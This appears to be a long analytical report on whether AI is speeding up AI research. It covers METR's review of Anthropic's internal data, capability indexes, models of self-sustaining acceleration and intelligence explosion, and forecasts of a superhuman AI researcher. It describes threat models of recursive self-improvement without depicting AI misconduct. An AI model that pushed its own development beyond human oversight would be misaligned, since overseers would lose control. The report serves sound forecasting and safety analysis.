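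Naam is right that a week-long horizon on METR's tests does not mean agents can do a week of research at OpenAI unsupervised. His data are less suited to measuring the size of the gap, because they reflect both the agents' ability and the quality of the requests. OpenAI could separate the two by giving its own researchers a random sample of the delegated tasks, with the same written instructions and no chance to ask questions, and scoring their work the same way as the agents'.

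## Is AI making AI progress faster?

AI is probably speeding up AI progress at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. But this finding covers one company and one kind of task, and Anthropic has kept most of the best evidence secret. Public data for the industry as a whole show a much smaller change.

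### Why faster coding need not mean faster progress

A researcher whose agent writes code ten times as fast still has to decide what to try, wait for the experiment to run and make sense of the result. Amdahl's law puts a number on the overall gain. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of which are spent coding. Making the coding ten times faster cuts those 60 days to 6, but the other 40 remain, so the project takes 46 days and goes about 2.2 times as fast. Coding then takes up only 13% of the project, so further improvements in coding add little. Even instant coding would make the project only 2.5 times as fast as it was originally.

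The law assumes that people keep working in the same way. When code takes less effort to write, they may build tools they would once have skipped, and gain more than the law predicts. But the law also leaves out two limits on AI research.

Computing power is one limit on how much AI can speed up research. If a team's chips can run 20 experiments a week and are always busy, preparing experiments twice as fast only makes the queue longer. AI would have to choose better experiments or make each one use less computing power, and both are harder than writing the code.

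The other limit is diminishing returns, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures progress in *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when a model of the same ability needs half as much computing power to train. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. If AI doubled a company's research effort once and then stopped improving, progress would speed up at first and then gradually slow again.

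### What does eight times as much code imply?

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, accepts that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. But he argues that if each line is as good as before, every standard economic model predicts that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

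To illustrate his reasoning, suppose research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half the time. However fast coding became, research could at most double in speed, because the other work would take as long as before. A reader of Kwa's LessWrong post noted that a team that wasted no effort would never more than double its code either. Anthropic's code grew eightfold, so either extra code can partly replace other work, and is therefore useful, or a lot of it is waste.

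In a less rigid model, research output might equal the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, would then produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase is fourfold and research doubles. If it takes four times as many lines, the useful increase is twofold, which yields about 1.4 times as much research.

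The argument therefore depends heavily on code quality having stayed the same, and there is reason to doubt that it has. Demirer and colleagues found that saved changes on GitHub grew far more than released software did. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion. Even if he is right about individual researchers, doubling their output might not double the company's progress, because they share its chips.

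### What METR did at Anthropic

Measuring Anthropic's progress directly avoids guessing how much its code is worth. METR did this between 12 August and 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

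The newsletter thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it could see:

- test results for unreleased models
- the history of algorithmic efficiency and computing power
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- spending on agents
- internal surveys and analyses.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out some particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a small amount of other information.

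In findings published on 5 November, METR judged overall that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

A separate, purely statistical estimate uses Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval accounts for the scatter of scores around the trend but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong things, which is one reason METR's overall range is wider.

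### How the capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks because the best models eventually get nearly everything right on any single one.

Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected result on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the results together. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. If models X and Y both took an easy test, and Y and Z both took a hard one, X and Z can each be compared with Y, and therefore with each other.

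Only the differences between scores matter, so Epoch AI could choose the scale freely. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how the two differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. He gives more weight to Anthropic's version because he thinks coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. If he is right about how the indexes differ, the AECI may be a worse guide to AI progress in other fields.

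### How to tell whether the trend has changed

To measure an acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against its date and fits a line that may bend at a chosen *breakpoint*:

score = *c* + *b* × *t* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *t*₀).

Here *t* is the date, *t*₀ is the breakpoint and *c* sets the height of the line. The score rises by *b* points a year before the breakpoint and *b* + *d* points a year after it, so the acceleration factor is (*b* + *d*)/*b*.

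The choice of breakpoint can greatly change the estimated acceleration. In estimates that Anthropic made in spring 2026, a break at Claude Opus 4.5 raised the slope from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. A break at Opus 4.6 raised it from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second result depended almost entirely on the jump to Claude Mythos Preview two months later.

The earlier slope matters just as much, because the acceleration is the new slope divided by the old one. If the index now rises by 29 points a year, the acceleration is 1.9 if the old rate was 15 points a year, but only 1.45 if it was 20. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, a return to the normal rate would look like an acceleration.

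Analysts also need to date every model the same way. Suppose the best score rises 15 points in a year when each model is dated from its release. If an analyst dates only the last model from the end of its training, three months before release, the same gain seems to have taken nine months. The rate then looks like 20 points a year, although progress hasn't sped up.

This matters because METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published lower estimates in its *system cards*, which describe a new model and its safety tests. The table shows how much the estimate depends on data and method.

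| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, using other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR added the new unreleased models. The two figures therefore do not independently confirm each other.

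The case for including unreleased models is strong because they are the company's latest work. thezvi notes that with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. A jump and a faster trend are hard to tell apart at first. If one line gains 8 points at once and then 15 a year, while another gains 29 every year, they are only 6 points apart after one year but 20 apart after two. METR's newer models fit the faster trend better, but they cover only a few months.

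### Have other companies sped up too?

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make its true acceleration smaller than 1.9. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case its own trend may be the better measure of real ability. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its rivals.

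Epoch AI's public index shows no doubling either. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 or 15 points a year Epoch AI had measured since 2024. A larger change came in April 2024, after which the best score grew about 90% faster than before.

These figures do not contradict METR's. The public index follows the best released model from any company, so it would not show an acceleration that had so far appeared mainly in one company's unreleased models. If Anthropic's acceleration is real and lasts, the public trend should rise faster once the company releases models of that quality. If the trend doesn't speed up then, the most likely explanation is that the AECI made the change look larger than it was.

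### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this very uncertain. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR reached this view partly because it is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training runs did not cause the company's speedup. But other causes, such as better ideas or more people, remain possible. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. The measured period starts in October 2025, so this weakens the link between the measured acceleration and AI.

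Staff estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

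METR had reason to be careful, having already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions in its February risk report (METR, 2026). In METR's own wider survey, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged such gains before.

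Even so, a 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubled pace for the company could both be true. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed roughly doubles. Making the same 55% a hundred times as fast would raise the overall speed to only 2.2 times the original. To make progress four times as fast, AI would have to speed up more than three-quarters of the work, including some of the planning and judgement that people still do.

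That fits what the staff told METR, that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. There were some signs that this would soon change. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR found no evidence that a lack of computing power, data or new ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these bottlenecks.

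### Can outsiders trust the estimate?

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether that material affected METR's findings. The public can therefore see that important evidence is missing but can't judge how strong it was.

The newsletter thezvi interprets METR as hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published numbers. This may be right, but METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's team had some internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The redacted evidence therefore might not settle the matter.

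An earlier episode shows why access matters. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

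KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The phrase "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of something like 1.3.

Anthropic's interests could have pushed the estimate in either direction. A high figure might appeal to investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. But it also brought Anthropic closer to its own safety threshold and gave regulators a reason to act. thezvi says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes bias towards a dramatic result less likely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

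The estimate's most serious weakness is that its index consists of tasks that are easy to score, and this would remain true even if Anthropic published everything. METR accepts that progress on messier work may have sped up less, so it limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. A doubled pace on those tasks is still important because a lot of AI engineering is of that kind, but it is not the same as a doubled pace of progress towards AGI, broadly defined.

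### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic said on 10 November that it had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Five days earlier, McCandlish had promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Cotra, quoted by thezvi, had already concluded from her colleagues' report that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold. METR thought the July models might already have crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

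The measurements alone are less clear, because the index's central estimate is 1.9 and its confidence interval extends well above and below the required 2.

METR and Anthropic's policy also use different baselines. METR used the average rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest earlier rate. If Anthropic's fastest earlier period was 20% above that average, an acceleration of 1.9 times METR's baseline would be about 1.6 times the policy's. But AI was already giving some help in 2025, so the acceleration would be larger if measured against research done without AI.

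The dispute over 1.9 or 2 matters less for the policy than Anthropic's unpublished forecast, because an expected doubling also counts.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubled pace could be a one-off gain or the start of a loop in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call the second case *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the company hires nobody and adds no computing power.

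Fully automating AI research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because each new idea could still be harder to discover than the last. Such acceleration is weaker than what Cunningham and colleagues call an *intelligence explosion*, in which capabilities would become infinite in a finite time.

Their condition uses *elasticities*. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% increase in one thing raises another by 0.5%. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* the amount by which researchers improve it each year, and *C* the capability of the resulting AI. Acceleration sustains itself if

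ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term is the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. The product is the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms. If either elasticity is zero, the product is zero and there is no feedback.

The total has to exceed 1 because progress is proportional. If *A* doubles, yearly improvements must also double to keep the same percentage growth rate. The values below are invented to show the difference.

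| First term | Loop through AI | Total | Growth rate after *A* doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Falls by 34% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Falls by 13% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Stays the same |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Rises by 15% |

In the second row, AI makes research much more productive, but growth still slows. So a company could get a lot of help from AI without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

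Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate with real data. They calculated that each extra point on the ECI would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15% to make up for research becoming harder. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggested that the actual gain had been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. At 9% a point, a 15-point rise, about a year's progress at the old rate, would make research 3.6 times as productive, when it would need to be at least 8.1 times as productive.

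By that estimate, the loop was not yet strong enough. But the 9% is based on engineers' reported gains, which may be too high. It is also an average over a period when AI's help was increasing, so the current figure may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

METR's finding does not show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Anthropic's pace could double even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself, because the company was also adding computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if computing power stopped growing.

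The elasticities can also fall as AI improves. If agents can do everything except choose good experiments, a shortage of people who can choose them will weaken the loop. A shortage of chips would also weaken it, though revenue from more useful AI might pay for more chips. That second loop, through the wider economy, is slower and depends on electricity, investment and governments as well as research.

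Even a strong feedback loop might improve only narrow abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI keeps improving at optimising AI research benchmarks but makes little progress at other valuable work. A company's internal index could then rise ever faster while its model remained poor at running a project or advising a customer.

To find out how strong the feedback loop is, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power. At least one company already has some of these numbers, since METR saw data on Anthropic's past algorithmic efficiency.

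## When do forecasters expect these milestones, and how good have their forecasts been?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that an AI able to take over all of a company's AI research would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Only three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecast's most bullish author, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Other forecasts of AI milestones range from 2027 into the next century. Most of the early dates come from extending a trend, most often METR's time horizon.

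### From a time horizon to a date

A forecaster who extends METR's trend has to choose four numbers: today's time horizon (*H*₀), the horizon that the milestone requires (*H*), the doubling time (*D*), and a factor (*g*) for how much shorter AI's horizon is on real work than on METR's tests. The wait is then

*D* × log₂(*g* × *H* / *H*₀).

The newest starting value is GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours, from September 2026. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000, so reaching a month-long horizon would take 2.1 doublings and a year-long one 5.6. The table uses both the newest doubling time, 3.6 months, and METR's original estimate of seven months. It also shows the effect of the 18-fold gap between tests and real work that OpenAI's October success rates imply at the 50% success level.

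| Required 50% horizon | Gap between tests and work | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | None | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One working month | 18-fold | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| One working year | None | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| One working year | 18-fold | August 2029 | May 2032 |

The earliest and latest dates are five years apart, although all eight start from the same measurement. The 18-fold gap adds 15 months at the fast rate and 29 at the slow one, and requiring a year instead of a month adds 13 and 25. The slower doubling time adds only 7 months to the shortest wait but 33 to the longest, because it lengthens every doubling. An error in the starting value matters less: if Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, every date would move back by one doubling.

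These choices are modest compared with those forecasters have made. For the coding milestones, suggested values for the required time horizon range from a month to 125 years, the figure chosen by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. That is a difference of 10.5 doublings, or more than three years at the fast rate and six at the slow one. Over that range, the required horizon affects the forecast date more than anything else does, and it also has the least evidence behind it.

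The gap is disputed too. The two- to threefold gap Redwood Research estimated in March would add only four to six months at the fast rate. A newer test suggests a larger problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on its capability index.

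### Why some models let the doubling time shrink

Some forecasters expect each doubling of AI's time horizon to take less time than the one before. One reason is that very long tasks may not need many new skills. Somebody who can run a six-month project can probably run a year-long one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a two-minute one might require learning something. A second reason is mathematical. If an AI became better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon would be infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite. A third reason is that AI may speed up the research that produces the next AI.

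Suppose each doubling takes a fraction *r* of the time of the previous one. Then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.9 and a first doubling of 3.6 months, AI would reach a year-long horizon in 16 months instead of 20. It would reach Lifland's 125 years in about 27 months instead of 45, and an infinite horizon in 36 months. A shrinking doubling time therefore brings a distant requirement forward much more than a nearby one.

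One user of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model turned off the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller increase in computing power and efficiency than the last, so the horizon grew exponentially with them. In that run, the automated coder did not arrive until 2042.

Historical evidence suggests that the doubling time is shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's newest figure is about 110 days. But a single speed-up around 2024, followed by steady growth, could produce a similar pattern, and METR has changed its tasks along the way.

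The project itself has lost some confidence in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how fast the uplift minus 1 doubles, then extend that trend to the level an automated coder would provide. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, three doublings would raise the uplift minus 1 from 0.5 to 4, making the uplift 5.

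This approach avoids choosing a horizon and measures help with actual work, but it requires knowing the uplift, which engineers have badly misjudged in the past. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead extrapolated AI companies' revenue as a second alternative.

### The revision of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled changed their minds most. By METR's figures, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and dividing 2 by 1.2 gives the speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

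They used several methods to turn this into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
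| Assume software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the project's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's acceleration turned out to be smaller, or limited to tasks that are easy to score, most of the dates would move together. The fifth method also assumes a feedback loop that nobody has yet shown to be strong enough.

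In the typical run behind the February date, AI's research judgement matches that of a median researcher at an AI company by September 2026. Ten days after the forecast came out, Kinniment and colleagues published the test in which METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That result is hard to reconcile with the forecast's assumption, although one task cannot settle how AI's judgement compares with a median researcher's.

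Keeping only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 also treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR said that the overall acceleration might be as low as 1.3. Suppose the 4% was a reasonable starting point, and that METR was five times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up really was 1.7 or more. The chance of such a speed-up would then rise to

(0.04 × 5) / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) ≈ 17%.

Lifland and colleagues would presumably reply that the 4% was the mistake. They think their old model was wrong but could not establish why, and they call that part of their analysis highly preliminary. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the model's dates moved later.

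thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but not with its size. The newsletter's author puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. He thinks forecasters should have moved months earlier, since AI companies had been describing the acceleration all along.

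Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of an intelligence explosion who found that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also wants far more concrete evidence. According to Mother Jones, most people in AI safety still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away.

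### What the companies say

OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target rather than a forecast. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports that when Sam Altman announced it in October 2025, he called it an internal goal that the company might completely fail to meet. By November 2026, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI was claiming "strong progress" towards it. The target can still be informative because OpenAI sees results from its unreleased models. But OpenAI will judge for itself whether it has succeeded, using a loose definition.

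In 2025, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction at all, made the prediction testable, and judged it unlikely to come true. It still looks unlikely, because in October 2026 AI at Anthropic was still mostly an assistant to researchers.

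### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about words?

In 2023 the research project AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The survey also asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, and researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Sarma and colleagues cite this 69-year difference.

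Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Some respondents may have been thinking about law, custom or customers who prefer a human, though the question was about what machines could do. Changing the wording moved the answer by more than any disagreement about METR's trend could. The respondents answered before coding agents were useful, so the survey is too old to show what researchers expect now.

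| Forecast | Made | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
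| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 |
| Khoja | 2025 | 95 points on the ten-ability test | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| AI Impacts' survey | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts' survey | 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

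Definitions matter much less to Lifland and colleagues. One of their milestones covers AI research and the other covers all white-collar work, yet they give a 35–65% chance that even the second will arrive before 2028. They expect the first system to build the second quickly. Someone who doubts that a machine good at AI research would soon become good at everything else could expect the two milestones to be decades apart. Part of the apparent disagreement over definitions is therefore about how quickly AI that can do AI research would lead to AI that can do other work.

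Disagreement about progress is easier to see when the milestone stays fixed. thezvi reports that Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mostly in response to one report. Most of the spread among forecasts made in 2026 comes from disagreement about how quickly AI is improving and how well test results carry over to real work. The breadth of the milestone and the age of the survey do more to explain the dates in the 2040s and beyond.

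### How AI 2027 has held up

The best-documented forecast to check is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, pass the human level around the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028.

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, not their median. The two can differ a lot, because a milestone can arrive decades after the most likely year but only a year or two before it. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance passes 50%. Many readers took the title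 as a prediction that the authors thought more likely than not.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the AI 2027 scenario's figures for 2025 and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The scenario, published in April 2025, places the move from full coding automation to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so the move would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, as Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected further delay because computing power and staff numbers would grow more slowly, though that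 expectation did not account for AI's own help with research.

The average combined very different results. By the project's own estimate, AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the level predicted for that point, but AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17%. A critic objected that the average had been raised by benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak measures of AI's usefulness. The criticism was fair in February, because the scenario's conclusion depends on the speed-up.

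By November the project had reversed its view of that number. Revenue had overtaken the scenario, and Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in nine months may partly reflect a change in how people measured the speed-up. If the newer figure is right, though, the scenario was slightly too cautious about this acceleration, the measure that matters most, even though it was too optimistic about many other measurable details.

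Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, from 2021. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers it remarkably accurate for something written before ChatGPT existed. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is a sympathetic judge, but he lists some errors. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and American restrictions on chip exports to China also came earlier than he had expected. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen.

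### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The project first moved its forecast dates later, then earlier. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding.

HotNews.ro, citing the Guardian, reported in January 2026 that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder was late 2029. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the International AI Safety Report, said then that many people had pushed their dates later over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was.

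The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier, and the November update moved them much earlier.

In December 2025 the project revised one of its assumptions, and eleven months later METR's report contradicted the revised version. METR estimated a large speed-up at Anthropic while people there were still writing instructions, reviewing code and choosing experiments. The original scenario may therefore have been closer to the truth on this point than the revised one.

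A forecaster whose median moves back by several years and then forward again within twelve months was too confident at some point, even if each change was a reasonable response to new evidence. The November revision should also have wide error bars, because another surprising report could move it again.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, also changed his forecast and then changed it back. In early 2025 he thought AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on METR's first suite, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. He wrote on Redwood's blog that an 80% success rate on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 seemed unlikely, and that full automation of AI research by then would probably take a breakthrough that pushed progress above the trend.

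In Redwood Research's post of spring 2026, he says the next models, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, were significantly better than he had expected, and that Opus 4.6 surprised him again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that he also underestimated how much research would speed up this year.

His prediction about month-long tasks now looks doubtful. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in spring 2026, which would have to double 5.4 times to reach a working month. AI would reach that length in November 2027, just before his deadline, if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, but not until 2029 if it doubled every seven months.

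Cotra made the same kind of error. She acknowledged it in her 2026 essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which she wrote after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do.

Extending METR's original trend would also have produced too low a forecast. OpenAI's o1 had a 40-minute horizon in December 2024. Doubling every seven months gives about 5 hours by September 2026, and Greenblatt's 2025 doubling time of 135 days gives about 18 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, on a newer set of tasks. After METR's first study, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study did not imply AGI within five years and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The study still does not imply AGI within five years, because a horizon on tidy programming tasks is a poor measure of general ability. But the case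 against the most aggressive forecasts is now much weaker, because the trend has sped up.

Panels of forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, put the chance at about 2%, and AI experts put it at about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Experts in the AI Impacts survey also revised their forecasts to catch up with events, putting the date when machines would beat people at every task 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022.

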